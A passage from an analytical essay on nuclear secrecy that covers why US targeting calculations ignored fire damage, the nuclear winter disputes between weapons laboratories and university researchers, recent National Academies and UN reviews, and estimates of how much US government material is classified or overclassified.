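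War planners looked for experts and data on blast damage. The American teams that surveyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki were told to measure it. Harold Brode, a physicist who spent decades studying nuclear explosions, recalled in a letter to Physics Today (2005) that some of the survey's authors were annoyed that fire got in the way. He also confirmed that civil engineers, but no comparable fire experts, helped develop the targeting method. By the early 1950s Air Force intelligence had a system of "vulnerability numbers" that predicted blast damage to different kinds of target with considerable accuracy.

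Nuclear tests added to planners' knowledge of blast. One of the best-known films of the period shows a house in Nevada collapsing in a March 1953 test. The testers had made the house highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast. John Lewis, who planned several tests for the Department of Defense, wrote in Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire* that engineers kept the heat experiments and the structural experiments apart. As results from these "sterile" structures replaced the Japanese data, fire damage faded in importance. Lewis thought his colleagues had slipped into "group-think", partly because the Atomic Energy Commission controlled the timing of the tests and left them too little time to understand one before the next.

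All of this was reasonable for people who wanted to measure blast. But after ten years, an analyst asked about fire could truthfully say that nobody knew how to calculate its damage, and could take that as a reason to keep working on blast.

The experience of World War II also gave some support to the belief that fire was unpredictable. Allied bombers attacked 71 German cities with firebombs, but only some of the attacks produced firestorms. Berlin went through many raids without a firestorm. Brode and colleagues themselves noted that Allied planners had found firestorms hard to create. Wind, rain, street widths and building materials all seemed to matter.

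Brode and Theodore Postol, a physicist whose calculations Eden relied on, thought the comparison was misleading because a nuclear bomb does not scatter fires the way a bomber fleet does. *Response to My Critics* (Eden, 2006) describes two groups of researchers who used different models. Those who thought firestorms were unpredictable modelled fire spreading from place to place, so small uncertainties built up at each step. Brode and Postol treated the burning region as one enormous source of heat. They argued that at that scale, street-level details and most rain, fog or snow hardly affect the result.

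Some insiders had expected mass fires from the start. In 1952 three analysts at RAND, the Air Force's research organisation, wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city must be expected to cause a firestorm as far as four miles out. Officials up to President Truman heard briefings on their study. In December 1960 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told his senior officers it was "certain that there will be many firestorms" beyond the area of blast damage. A week earlier Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, had complained to the president that the damage estimates left out fire.

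The joint planning staff replied in a June 1961 study that firestorms "may or may not occur", and cited Nagasaki as a city that had not had one. Eden, following Postol, disagrees, arguing that Nagasaki's sloping valley acted like a fireplace with a flue.

The staff's task was to guarantee that targets would be destroyed, so leaving out uncertain damage was the cautious choice. But their figures went to officials who needed to know how many people an attack would kill, and it was reckless to leave that damage out of an estimate of deaths.

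### How fire nearly entered the plan

Brode turned to studying fire in the late 1970s, with funding from the Defense Nuclear Agency. At the start of 1981 his prediction program was still only a flow diagram. By June 1983 he and Richard Small were arguing that fire predictions could be "as reliable as corresponding blast damage predictions". Over the rest of the decade they and their colleagues developed a method that war planners could have used alongside the blast calculations. They aimed to give each target a single rating for both effects.

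Officials kept asking for more work. In 1988 Brode was told in a letter that usable fire predictions were still a long way off. In the early 1990s, Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the joint planning staff, cancelled the research. He still thought fire was unpredictable, but also that calculating its effects was unnecessary. "Fire is gravy," he told Eden, meaning that it would only make an already devastating attack worse.

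Colley's second reason is more revealing than his first. Better physics could have resolved his doubts about predicting fire damage, but he saw no use for even a correct prediction. His argument makes sense if the only question is whether the attack will be destructive enough. It also implies that the plan called for more destruction than necessary, which Burke and Kistiakowsky had complained about 30 years earlier.

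The Pentagon regained some interest in fire in the late 1990s. Brode presented a review of nuclear fire damage at a defence workshop in Albuquerque in September 2004, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence*, a catalogue of their papers. Two years later, Eden wrote that the people who wanted the war plan to account for fire damage had still not succeeded.

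### Motives

Eden rejects the obvious suspicion that the Air Force ignored fire in order to buy more bombs. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* came close to suggesting this when it introduced her article by saying that planners who counted blast alone "were able to demand a far larger nuclear arsenal than necessary". Brode and Lewis, both insiders, said they had seen no conspiracy. They had an interest in saying so, but they also endorsed most of Eden's criticism.

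Self-interest could still help explain why the error lasted. The method made more weapons seem necessary, so the Air Force had little reason to look for a mistake in it. Burke, who did object, led the Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money.

Hughes, a historian of technology, suggested instead that officials found mass fire too horrible to think about, or feared that citizens would turn against the arsenal if they knew about it. Eden had considered both ideas but found no special sensitivity about fire among the military and no fear that the details of their calculations would reach the public. She accepted that a study of the most senior officers might reveal more unease.

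### What secrecy contributed

Eden's finding is evidence against the simplest argument about secrecy, that officials classified their methods to hide the danger of fire from voters. A more modest argument is that secrecy excluded people who would have corrected the mistake.

There is some evidence that secrecy helped keep fire out of damage estimates. In February 1957 Captain John Morse, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, told its chairman about a Pentagon study that questioned the habit of ignoring "bonus" effects. The study had concluded that smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted all the effects of a nuclear explosion. Morse wrote that the Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy, which nobody could have done if it had already been in libraries. His letter mentions fallout but not fire, and no copy survives to show whether the study covered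 fire.

The next month Gerard Smith, the State Department official who later questioned the casualty studies, wanted to correct Secretary of State John Foster Dulles about how destructive large bombs were, but had to stop because other people in the room lacked the right clearance. When he finally briefed Dulles, he measured the destruction by overpressure and left out fire.

Other evidence suggests that openness would not have been enough to bring fire into the estimates. In 1950 the physicist Hans Bethe published maps in *Scientific American* comparing the effects of a 10-kiloton and a 10-megaton bomb. They appeared in the article whose first printing the Atomic Energy Commission had destroyed. From the 1960s the Office of Civil Defense paid for research on mass fires, and its contractors discussed the work at annual meetings in California and issued unclassified summaries. These fire scientists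 worked outside the targeting staff, and many of them also doubted that anyone could predict a firestorm. In 1979 *The Effects of Nuclear War*, an unclassified study for Congress, stated that despite intense study of mass fire there was "no basis for estimating its probability".

By the mid-1980s the opposing view was public too. *Fire in Targeting Urban/Industrial Areas* (Brode and Small, 1983), presented at a conference, argued that fire might add significantly to urban damage. *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas* (Postol, 1986) and *The Physics of Large Urban Fires* were also publicly available. Colley cancelled the research despite this published work.

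Anyone could learn that a large bomb would burn a city, but a critic also needed to know that the official method gave fire no weight, which was much harder to find out because the method's application to real targets was secret. The released copy of the 1961 study still has huge deletions, and when Burr wrote in 2004, the papers on the decision to end the research remained classified. A member of Congress who had read Postol would not have known to ask Colley about the omission. Secrecy made it easier for the error to persist, though it probably did not cause it.

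### Objections to the study

The physicist Peter Zimmerman made the sharpest attack in *Whole World on Fire* (2005), a review for *Physics Today* in which he denied that anyone had overlooked fire. He wrote that specialists had known for decades that the largest weapons were mainly incendiary, and that no reliable method of calculating mass fires existed until the 1980s. He accused Eden of seeing a conspiracy where there was only "government at work as usual", and argued that she had chosen a burst height that made blast look weak.

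Zimmerman apologised in Physics Today for misreading the example as a 100-kiloton bomb exploding on the ground, but he still objected to the height. He calculated that a fair comparison with Hiroshima needed an explosion at about 5,000 feet. Brode answered that 1,500 feet was a sensible choice against the Pentagon, which has vital rooms several levels below ground. A planner might well choose the lower height for that building, but it exaggerates the advantage of fire over blast for bombs in general. The table above uses a height close to Zimmerman's, and fire still destroys more than blast by most measures.

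His other objection partly supports Eden. She asked why specialists' knowledge of fire did not reach the targeting calculations, and never claimed that they lacked it. Zimmerman conceded "an element of truth" in the argument that the military chose weapons by their blast. It is harder to say whether a method for predicting fire damage could have existed earlier. Brode told Eden that fire predictions could have gone into targeting in 1948, 1954 or 1958. Nobody paid for the attempt, so the lack of a method before the 1980s doesn't show that one was impossible.

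The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson objected that a sociologist of science should explain why two groups of experts disagreed without declaring one of them right. He also suspected that Brode's computer models contained adjustable "fudge factors". Eden replied that she had meant to stay neutral but had come to find Brode and Postol convincing, and that asking why planners ignored fire made little sense unless fire damage was predictable. She admitted that Brode and Postol's calculations might be wrong. No one can test them at full scale. If the calculations are wrong, the planners' doubts would look like good judgement, but counting fire damage as zero would still need defending.

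Gusterson also wanted to know what British and Soviet planners had done. Eden had asked historians and a few retired Russian generals but got no clear answer. The lack of a comparison is the most serious gap for anyone using her book as evidence about secrecy. A detailed history of one organisation can establish that a mechanism operated, because the documents show who hired whom, what they tested and what they told their critics. It can also refute the assumption that experts working in secret with large budgets will find their own mistakes, but it cannot show how common such mistakes are or whether a more open planning staff would have avoided this one.

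Eden compares the case with civilian disasters such as the sinking of the *Titanic* and the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940. Engineers also missed dangers outside the problems they were used to solving in those cases, even without official secrecy. But Zimmerman pointed out that the civilian engineers learned quickly from one or two failures, while the targeting agencies did not change in five decades. *Whole World on Fire*, Bakich's short review of the book, notes that organisations find change especially hard when the consequences of not changing aren't immediately visible. When a bridge falls down, everyone can see that its designers made a mistake. Nobody has ever carried out a nuclear war plan, so the planners could only have been corrected by criticism from the very few people who could see their calculations.

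## Nuclear winter research inside and outside the weapons laboratories

Planners who left fire out of their damage estimates also left out its smoke. If enough cities burned, the smoke might block sunlight and ruin harvests across the world, an effect called nuclear winter. Many of its victims would live in countries that no weapon hit, so it is probably the strongest reason to treat nuclear war as a threat to the species as well as to the states that fight. Scientists in the American weapons laboratories and others without clearances have studied it since the early 1980s, which gives a rare chance to compare closed and open research on the same question.

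### From burning cities to failed harvests

Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, divide the process into steps, each dependent on the one before. The number, power and targets of the weapons determine which areas catch fire. The amount of smoke depends on what burns. Wooden houses give off relatively little, while oil, asphalt, rubber and plastics produce thick black smoke. Very intense fires tend to make less smoke, but a larger share of it is soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight best.

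The height that the soot reaches is critical because it affects how long the soot stays in the atmosphere. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow wash soot out within days or weeks. The stratosphere above it has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. A fire's heat carries smoke upwards. Sunlight then warms the soot and the air around it, which can lift the smoke further. Scientists observed this in 2017, when smoke from wildfires in British Columbia climbed from about 12 to 23 kilometres in two months.

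The share of sunlight that passes straight through an even layer of soot is roughly e^(−km), where *m* is the mass of soot above each square metre of ground and *k* is the area that one gram can shade, about 7.5 square metres. Five million tonnes of soot, a common assumption for a war between India and Pakistan, would come to about 0.01 grams per square metre if spread over the whole planet, and would block about 7 per cent of direct sunlight. The usual figure for a war between the United States and Russia is 150 million tonnes, which would block about 89 per cent. Half as much soot would still block 67 per cent, so halving the number of burning cities would not halve the loss of direct sunlight.

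Land cools within days or weeks, the oceans cool more slowly, and rainfall drops. Even a small fall in average temperature can make crops fail, because one frost at the wrong time can kill them and a cool summer may leave them unripe when autumn frosts arrive. Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a large war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. They took the amount of soot in the stratosphere as given, so any error in that amount would carry over into their estimates.

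### Chemists and Martian dust

In 1980 *Ambio*, a journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, commissioned a series of studies on nuclear war. The editors asked the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks to study its effects on the atmosphere. Earlier researchers had worried mostly about fallout and damage to the ozone layer. While reworking the chemistry, Crutzen and Birks realised that burning forests, cities and oil would also produce enormous amounts of smoke. They argued in June 1982 that the smoke could darken much of the northern hemisphere for weeks, but they did not calculate how far temperatures would fall.

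The American scientists Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, whose initials gave their paper the name TTAPS, had studied planets, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. Spacecraft had shown that dust storms on Mars warm the upper air and cool the ground. The group was applying this finding to dust from nuclear explosions when Crutzen and Birks drew attention to smoke. The TTAPS paper appeared in *Science* in December 1983. In its main scenario, a war of 5,000 megatons, land temperatures fell to about −20°C within a month. An attack of 100 megatons on about 100 cities also produced severe cooling, although it used less than 1 per cent of the explosive power in the superpowers' arsenals.

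The model was crude. It had no seasons, and it represented the Earth as either all land or all ocean, so the sea could not warm the continents. Later three-dimensional models gave less cooling. A civil defence review, *Nuclear Winter: Implications for Civil Defense*, put the cooling at 15 to 25°C for a war in summer and a few degrees for one in winter. The review judged that people equipped for a normal January could survive the cold, and that the main danger was to food.

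By 1983 the United States had owned nuclear weapons for 38 years. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger's adviser on nuclear weapons admitted that the Pentagon, and scientists in general, "ought to be a bit chagrined" at having missed the effects of smoke. He was right to include the scientists, because the burning of Hiroshima was public knowledge and nobody needed secret data to ask where the smoke from a hundred such fires would go. In a 1975 study, the National Academy of Sciences considered dust and ozone but overlooked smoke.

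Open research was therefore slow too, but it had the advantage that no official had to decide that a chemist or an expert on Mars had a need to know. Crutzen and Birks could work on nuclear war because a journal asked them to. Open research was never completely separate from government, though. Turco had worked on weapons effects, and the group drew on Harold Brode's research into urban fires. Two of its members worked for NASA, where they faced pressure not to present their findings.

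### What officials knew, and when

The released files suggest that American officials missed the danger of nuclear winter until 1982, learned of it from open research and then declined to change their plans. The files do not support the suspicion that the weapons laboratories had known for years and kept quiet.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two American weapons design laboratories, completed a study in August 1983, four months before the TTAPS paper came out. The National Security Archive's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) describes the study's main scenario, in which some 6,300 warheads with a total yield of 5,300 megatons set fire to cities and forests. Smoke could cut the light reaching the ground in the northern hemisphere by 90 per cent or more and cool continental areas by up to 30°C, with average cooling over land of 5 to 10°C. The team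 warned that its assumption that smoke would move and wash out as it does in a normal atmosphere was "clearly not valid", but it had no way of modelling anything else.

The Livermore study was internal but unclassified. It credited Crutzen and Birks with prompting the work, and the Livermore researchers had an early version of TTAPS, which had been circulating since March. In the same month as the study, Michael MacCracken, one of the project's leaders, told a conference in Sicily that a nuclear war could cause substantial cooling for weeks or months. The public did not see the full study for about 40 years, but anyone who followed the subject could have learned its main conclusion in 1983.

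The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency was at first reluctant to pay for a large research effort. Its briefing of February 1984, also unclassified, described the cooling as "atmospheric trauma" and reported a serious potential for severe consequences, along with very large uncertainties. That month President Reagan told the British opposition leader, Neil Kinnock, in a conversation that officials recorded as secret, that nuclear winter was theoretically possible. He was, if anything, more forthcoming in public. At a press conference a year later, he recalled the famines that followed a volcanic eruption in the early nineteenth century and asked what a nuclear war would do if a single volcano could do that.

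Some doubt remains because the detailed reports of Livermore's research groups are still closed, as is a second report on nuclear winter that the Pentagon sent to Congress in 1986. A Soviet scientist, Vitalii Tsygichko, later said that Soviet military experts had reached similar findings in the 1970s. If he was right, one government did know about the danger first, and secrecy kept the rest of the world from learning about it for several years. His claim rests on an interview, and no released Soviet study supports it.

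### The decision to wait

Congress required the Pentagon to explain what nuclear winter meant for strategy, targeting, arms control and civil defence. Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, accepted that some cooling might occur but argued that nobody could predict how much, and that American policy was "fundamentally sound" in any case. The White House science adviser called the report "mostly mush". Senator William Cohen, who had asked for the evaluation, doubted that anyone could have done it in 17 pages.

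The following year Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) interviewed scientists and officials. GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (1986) judged the theory plausible but highly uncertain. An official on the Joint Chiefs' planning staff told the auditors that nobody had issued or planned any new guidance because of nuclear winter, and confirmed that planners still counted only blast.

A reasonable argument for waiting was that a government that redesigned its arsenal around a mistaken theory could make war more likely. Jeremiah Gertler, a RAND analyst, suggested ways to reduce the smoke, such as not targeting highly combustible cities and using smaller warheads. But he warned that if only one superpower took nuclear winter seriously, the other might believe it could fight and win.

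The administration cited uncertainty as a reason not to act, but did rather little to reduce it. An interagency committee had discussed spending $50 million on research over five years. For 1986 the government added $2 million to the $3.5 million it had already planned to spend, and the formal plan included no funding levels for later years. The White House science office asked GAO to delete the discussion of funding options from its report, and complained that the report gave the theory more validity than it deserved. GAO rejected both the request and the complaint.

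Some of the most alarming official work was not secret but attracted little attention. In 1985 a contractor warned the Pentagon that moving people from cities to the countryside might not improve their long-term chances of survival. The Pentagon had not released the study but gave it to a newspaper under the Freedom of Information Act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*.

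Three years later a government panel examined an international study of what nuclear war would do to farming. The Committee on Interagency Radiation Research and Policy Coordination's *Review of SCOPE 28 Report on Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (1988) describes its computer simulations of maize and soybeans. If temperatures fell by 5 to 15°C for even a short time, crops across the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere could fail completely in the first season. The panel thought the international study's worst case might be a "gross underestimation" of the effects on people, mainly because modern farms depend on fuel, fertiliser, irrigation, transport and markets. Without these, the panel expected food production to approach zero even if the climate stayed normal.

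The panel took the predicted cooling as a starting point and did not confirm it. The president's science adviser stressed this in a cover letter, adding that the underlying data had since proved faulty and that approving the method did not mean endorsing the conclusions. The government printed the review and put it on sale, but it received no notice at the time and started no debate.

### The view from the CIA

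The one important American document on nuclear winter that was classified is a 1984 CIA report marked Secret. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* examines what Soviet leaders believed about the theory, how Moscow was using it for propaganda, and what it might mean for Soviet strategy. The report acknowledges that the idea could fundamentally change how people think about nuclear war, but does not try to judge whether the theory was true.

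The analysts concluded that Soviet researchers had borrowed American models and data, simplified them, and used exaggerated figures for smoke. They also found that the researchers admitted large uncertainties in private while insisting in public that the effects were certain. The analysts expected no change in Soviet weapons policy, partly because the evidence was not yet convincing but mainly because Soviet leaders could see no response in American weapons programmes. Weinberger was about to tell Congress that American policy could stay as it was, so each government could point to the other's inaction.

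The analysts also noted that the Soviet Union might suffer worse cooling than the United States, because winds would bring it smoke from America and Europe sooner than they would carry Soviet smoke to America. They framed a danger to everyone in national terms, but an intelligence agency's job is to study the rival. Their focus is also less damning because several other parts of the government had studied the danger itself.

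Secrecy did hamper the study of likely targets. GAO found that scientists had to rely on speculation or unclassified opinion about them because the war plans were highly classified. Targets largely determine the result, since a strike on a missile silo on a prairie produces much less smoke than a strike on an oil refinery beside a city. Livermore and the Defense Nuclear Agency could examine target scenarios in detail, but outside scientists could not check whether their assumptions resembled the real plan.

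### Why the laboratories and the universities disagree

Interest faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, Brian Toon and others began publishing studies of a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan. They first found that land would cool by 1 to 2°C for several years. They also re-examined a large American-Russian war and found cooling of 7 to 8°C that lasted for years and was still 4°C after a decade.

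Los Alamos, the other American weapons design laboratory, published a very different result in 2018. Jon Reisner and colleagues used a scenario and climate model that the university groups had used. In the scenario, India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs about the size of Hiroshima's. When Reisner's team placed 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper troposphere, as the earlier groups had done, they got similar cooling. They then simulated the fires, which produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather could remove it.

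| Study of an India-Pakistan war | How the soot gets into the climate model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mills and colleagues (2014), universities and civilian laboratories | Researchers assume the amount and place it high up | Global cooling of 1.1°C in the first year, reaching 1.6°C after five |
| Reisner and colleagues (2018), Los Alamos | A fire model calculates the amount and height | Modest changes for a few years and no nuclear winter |
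| Wagman and colleagues (2020), Livermore | A fire model calculates the height for different amounts of fuel | More cooling than Los Alamos found, but for less time than Mills found |

The groups broadly agree about what soot does once it is in the stratosphere but disagree about how much gets there, which depends heavily on fuel. Several university studies estimated the fuel in a city from its population density and assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima. This method gives high fuel estimates for densely populated cities in India and Pakistan. The Los Alamos team surveyed the combustible material in a particular area and simulated how fire would spread through it.

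Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected in 2019 that the fire simulated at Los Alamos was not typical of the mass fires that would follow attacks on crowded South Asian cities. A firestorm consumes nearly all the fuel inside it and drives smoke much higher than a fire that spreads along a front. Reisner's team responded with simulations that used more fuel and still found that little soot reached the stratosphere. Scouras and colleagues trace the dispute mainly to assumptions about fuel and about whether a firestorm would form. Uncertainty about whether one would form had also helped to keep fire out of the targeting calculations.

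The Los Alamos study was an advance because it simulated the fire, which is better in principle than assuming where the smoke goes. But a detailed simulation of the wrong kind of city would be misleading, and nobody has good data on how modern cities burn after a nuclear explosion. The Livermore result is the most important here because a second weapons laboratory used a similar method and found a larger effect on the climate. It suggests that the effect depends on local conditions, and that nuclear winter is neither certain nor a myth.

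### The National Academies' review

Congress asked for an independent assessment in its defence law for 2021, and the National Academies published one on 25 June 2025. In the first phase of its work, which required access to classified information, the committee examined computer models of the smoke and other particles that nuclear explosions and their fires would release. The second phase was an unclassified review of the science, from the explosions through to the effects on society.

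The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) offers four scenarios for future researchers to model:

- a large exchange between major powers, with 2,000 warheads;
- a moderate exchange, with 400;
- a war between regional powers, with 150;
- a single explosion.

The committee criticised earlier studies that had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, or had assumed that a country would fire everything it had. It thought a country was more likely to use about half its arsenal.

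But the committee ran no models of its own and did not say how much cooling any of the four scenarios would cause. It found large uncertainties at every step, which accumulate from one step to the next. Knowledge was weakest about the fires and their emissions, and about how people and economies would respond. Committee members had seen classified work on emissions and still considered this one of the least understood parts of the problem, which suggests that the government has no secret answer to the question dividing the two camps.

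The terms of the study excluded radioactive fallout, so it is a poor guide to the total harm from a nuclear war, particularly for neighbouring countries. Fallout was also the subject on which open science had most embarrassed governments in the 1950s. The committee's main recommendation was that different groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists do when they study global warming. It wanted the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, to convene experts to produce more realistic scenarios. If officials publish those scenarios, outside researchers will need to guess less about targets.

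### Does employment explain the split?

Andrew Ross, a historian at Georgetown University, argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe climate effects, while those at the weapons laboratories have played them down. If smoke from a successful first strike would starve the attacker's own population, the strike makes no sense, and neither do some of the weapons that the laboratories design. Ross also complains that laboratory scientists do not collaborate with civilian researchers, who learn about the laboratories' work from conferences and journals.

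Defenders of the laboratories can reply that a motive for wanting a result does not make the result wrong. The Los Alamos team published its method and gave a physical reason for its finding, which critics have to answer on its merits. Scientists who want nuclear disarmament have preferences too, and Ross accepts that neither side was politically neutral.

The historical record also only partly fits his account. Livermore projected severe cooling in 1983, and its 2020 study contradicted the mildest findings from Los Alamos. Edward Teller, Livermore's founder and the theory's most famous opponent, stressed the uncertainties but conceded that nobody had ruled nuclear winter out. Outside the weapons laboratories, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, who worked at a civilian research centre, produced some of the studies that reduced the early estimates. George Rathjens of MIT, who supported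 arms control, strongly criticised the TTAPS paper.

Ross is more persuasive about the lack of collaboration. He argues that the laboratories have far more money and computing power than the universities, and could use them to design tests whose assumptions both sides accept in advance. The model comparison that the National Academies recommended would be such a test. Ross does not accuse the laboratories of falsifying anything, and he agrees that much criticism of the civilian work is legitimate. His suspicion would carry much more weight if a laboratory refused to take part in the comparison.

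### A panel at the United Nations

The United Nations last studied nuclear winter in 1988. Scientists from several countries worked together on the report and concluded that a major nuclear war carried a high risk of disrupting the global environment, and that the remaining scientific doubts were unlikely to change this conclusion (United Nations, 1988). In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed a new study. When the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted that November, 144 states supported the proposal, 30 abstained, and Britain, France and Russia opposed it. China was the only nuclear-armed state in favour, and the United States abstained.

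Britain's stated reason was that the world did not need a scientific panel to know that nuclear war would be devastating. This is true of the countries under attack but much less true of the rest of the world, because published estimates for a regional war range from almost no lasting change in climate to a famine that kills hundreds of millions of people or more. Knowing only that nuclear war would be devastating does not help a government in Africa or South America decide how much grain to store. Surveys also suggest that many people know little about nuclear winter.

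The General Assembly set up the panel on 24 December 2024. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the secretary-general appointed 21 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Their subjects range from atmospheric science to public health and economics, and unlike the National Academies' committee, they will cover radiation. The panel's chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, addressed the disarmament committee in October 2025. The experts were still preparing their report in 2026 and must deliver it to the General Assembly in 2027. They cannot make any government show them its target list, so they will probably have to guess where the bombs would fall, as independent scientists did in the 1980s.

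## How much is classified, and how much of it needs to be

The target lists that the UN's experts want to see are a tiny part of what governments keep secret. Nobody knows the full amount, even in the United States, where agencies reported yearly totals for decades. These totals are weaker evidence of out-of-control secrecy than they seem, though critics often quote them as proof.

### A classified Library of Congress

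Galison made the best-known estimate of the volume of classified material in 2004. He took the official count of about 33 million classification actions in 2001 and assumed 10 pages for each, which gives about 330 million pages for the year. Harvard's libraries added about 60 million pages that year, less than a fifth as many. At that rate, 25 years of classification would produce roughly 8 billion pages, slightly more than the 7.5 billion he estimated for the Library of Congress.

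The result depends heavily on the number of pages per action. Galison preferred a Department of Energy average of 10, but noted in a footnote that a government commission had put it at 3 in 1994. He also conceded that the 25-year total would be halved if the yearly number had risen in a straight line from zero.

| Pages per action | Pages classified in 2001 | Compared with Harvard's additions | 25 years at the 2001 rate | 25 years of steady growth from zero |
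| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 330 million | 5.5 times | 8.3 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 3 | 99 million | 1.7 times | 2.5 billion | 1.2 billion |

Galison also used costs to arrive at the same total. The government spent $5.5 billion on protecting classified documents in 2001, and the Department of Energy spent about 30 cents a year on each of its own. He concluded that about 7.5 billion pages were under protection. But the figures as printed do not support that estimate. Dividing $5.5 billion by 30 cents gives about 18 billion documents, or 180 billion pages at 10 pages each.

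A more basic problem is that each classification action is the marking of a document, and more than 99 per cent of the markings were derivative, meaning that the document reused information already classified. If an analyst summarises a secret report in a note, and a colleague quotes the note in a briefing, the government has three classified documents but may have only one secret. A library buys a book once and does not count the drafts and letters behind it, so Galison was comparing office paper with published books. A fairer comparison would be with the government's unclassified office paper, for which he gives no figure.

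His boldest claim was that the classified world is five to ten times larger than the open literature in libraries. The growth rates support this if one accepts 10 pages per classification action. Comparing the four million people who have clearances with the country's 500,000 college professors also supports it, but many people with clearances guard buildings or repair aircraft and write very little. His own estimate of the total classified holdings, about one Library of Congress, does not support the claim.

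Even the lowest 25-year total in the table is more than a billion pages, so Galison was right that the secret archive is enormous. But over two decades the government had released 1.1 billion of the roughly 1.6 billion pages in historically valuable documents at least 25 years old. The Department of Energy, which holds many of the nuclear records, was much further behind. In 1995 the National Research Council estimated that the department had 280 million classified pages, which its reviewers would need 9,000 years to read. That was ten times an estimate from a few years earlier, so the department evidently had little idea how much it was keeping.

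### What the oversight office counted

Galison's figure of 33 million came from a small office in the National Archives that supervises classification for the president. Each year the office asked agencies how many original and derivative classification decisions they had made.

| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions | Derivative decisions per original one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
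| 2001 | 260,678 | 33 million | about 130 |
| 2014 | 46,800 | 78 million | about 1,700 |
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55 million | about 1,400 |
| 2017 | 58,501 | 49 million | about 840 |

Counts of original and derivative classification decisions are not good measures of how much the government was hiding, and they give conflicting impressions. Original decisions fell by 85 per cent between 2001 and 2016, while derivative decisions more than doubled by 2014 and then fell by almost a third in two years.

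One original decision can cover a single memo or an entire weapons programme. Everyone who follows an official's classification guide makes derivative decisions, so the number of original decisions can fall simply because an agency has better guides. The derivative count depends on what agencies treat as a document. In fiscal 2009 the office changed its instructions to include email and other electronic records, and the total rose from about 23 million to about 55 million in one year. Many agencies also estimated their totals from samples.

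The most important omission here concerns nuclear weapons. The office counted decisions to classify information under the presidential order, but Restricted Data is secret without anyone deciding to classify it. A weapon designer's notes could therefore be among the country's most closely guarded papers and not be counted.

The Information Security Oversight Office stopped reporting the government-wide counts after fiscal 2017 because, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, agencies' data had been so poor and inconsistent. The office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) gives no total for classified documents or decisions. It describes one agency that claimed to have created hundreds of classified documents, most of which were email replies or forwards. If agencies often counted this way in earlier years, the old totals counted many messages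 several times.

The cost figures are also hard to interpret. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023, and $983 million in 2024. The Information Security Oversight Office could not tell whether spending had really changed this much or agencies had changed their accounting.

It did have a firm count of the officials with authority to make original classification decisions, which was 1,661 in fiscal 2024, 60 per cent fewer than in 2001. The reduction may have made little difference to secrecy, because some of these officials hardly used their authority. At one agency, inspectors found four who had not made a classification or declassification decision in nearly 15 years.

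### Estimating how much is unnecessary

Several officials have guessed what share of classified information should not be secret. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a congressional hearing in 2004 that it might be half. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said about three-quarters of the classified material he had read did not need protection. Rodney McDaniel, who worked on Ronald Reagan's National Security Council staff, thought only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets.

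These guesses range from 50 to 90 per cent partly because the three people had seen different material. Kean was reading about a plot that had already succeeded, so much of the information had lost its value to an enemy. None of them had drawn a sample. Still, Haave was defending the system and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

Audits sample real documents, but most check whether the paperwork is correct, which doesn't show whether the information needs to be secret. In fiscal 2024 the oversight office's inspectors read 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors in 34 per cent. The most common error was a missing list of sources. They also found faults in eight of the nine classification guides they examined. Three of these guides gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much of the decision to the reader. This is more worrying because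 thousands of later markings can depend on one guide.

In 2006 the same office audited whether records that agencies had withdrawn from the open shelves of the National Archives qualified for classification. The auditors examined 1,353 of the more than 25,000 withdrawn records, and judged that 24 per cent of this sample clearly did not qualify and another 12 per cent were doubtful. But these were old records that had already been public, so the proportion might be quite different for recent ones.

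Appeals give another measure. A person whose request for a document fails can eventually appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. In fiscal 2024 the panel ruled on 33 documents. It released 20 in full and 6 in part, and kept 7 secret, so it overruled the agency at least partly in 79 per cent of cases. But the 20 documents released in full contained only 140 of the 436 pages.

People appeal when they expect to win, so the rate for all classified documents is probably lower. Old documents also become safer with time. One of the successful appeals concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, and a paper on that subject might have needed to be secret then but clearly no longer did in 2024. The panel's slowness adds to overclassification by keeping documents secret after the need has passed. About 1,200 appeals were waiting. The panel decided 14 that year, closed 44 without a decision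 and received 34 new ones. At that pace, it would need 50 years to clear the backlog.

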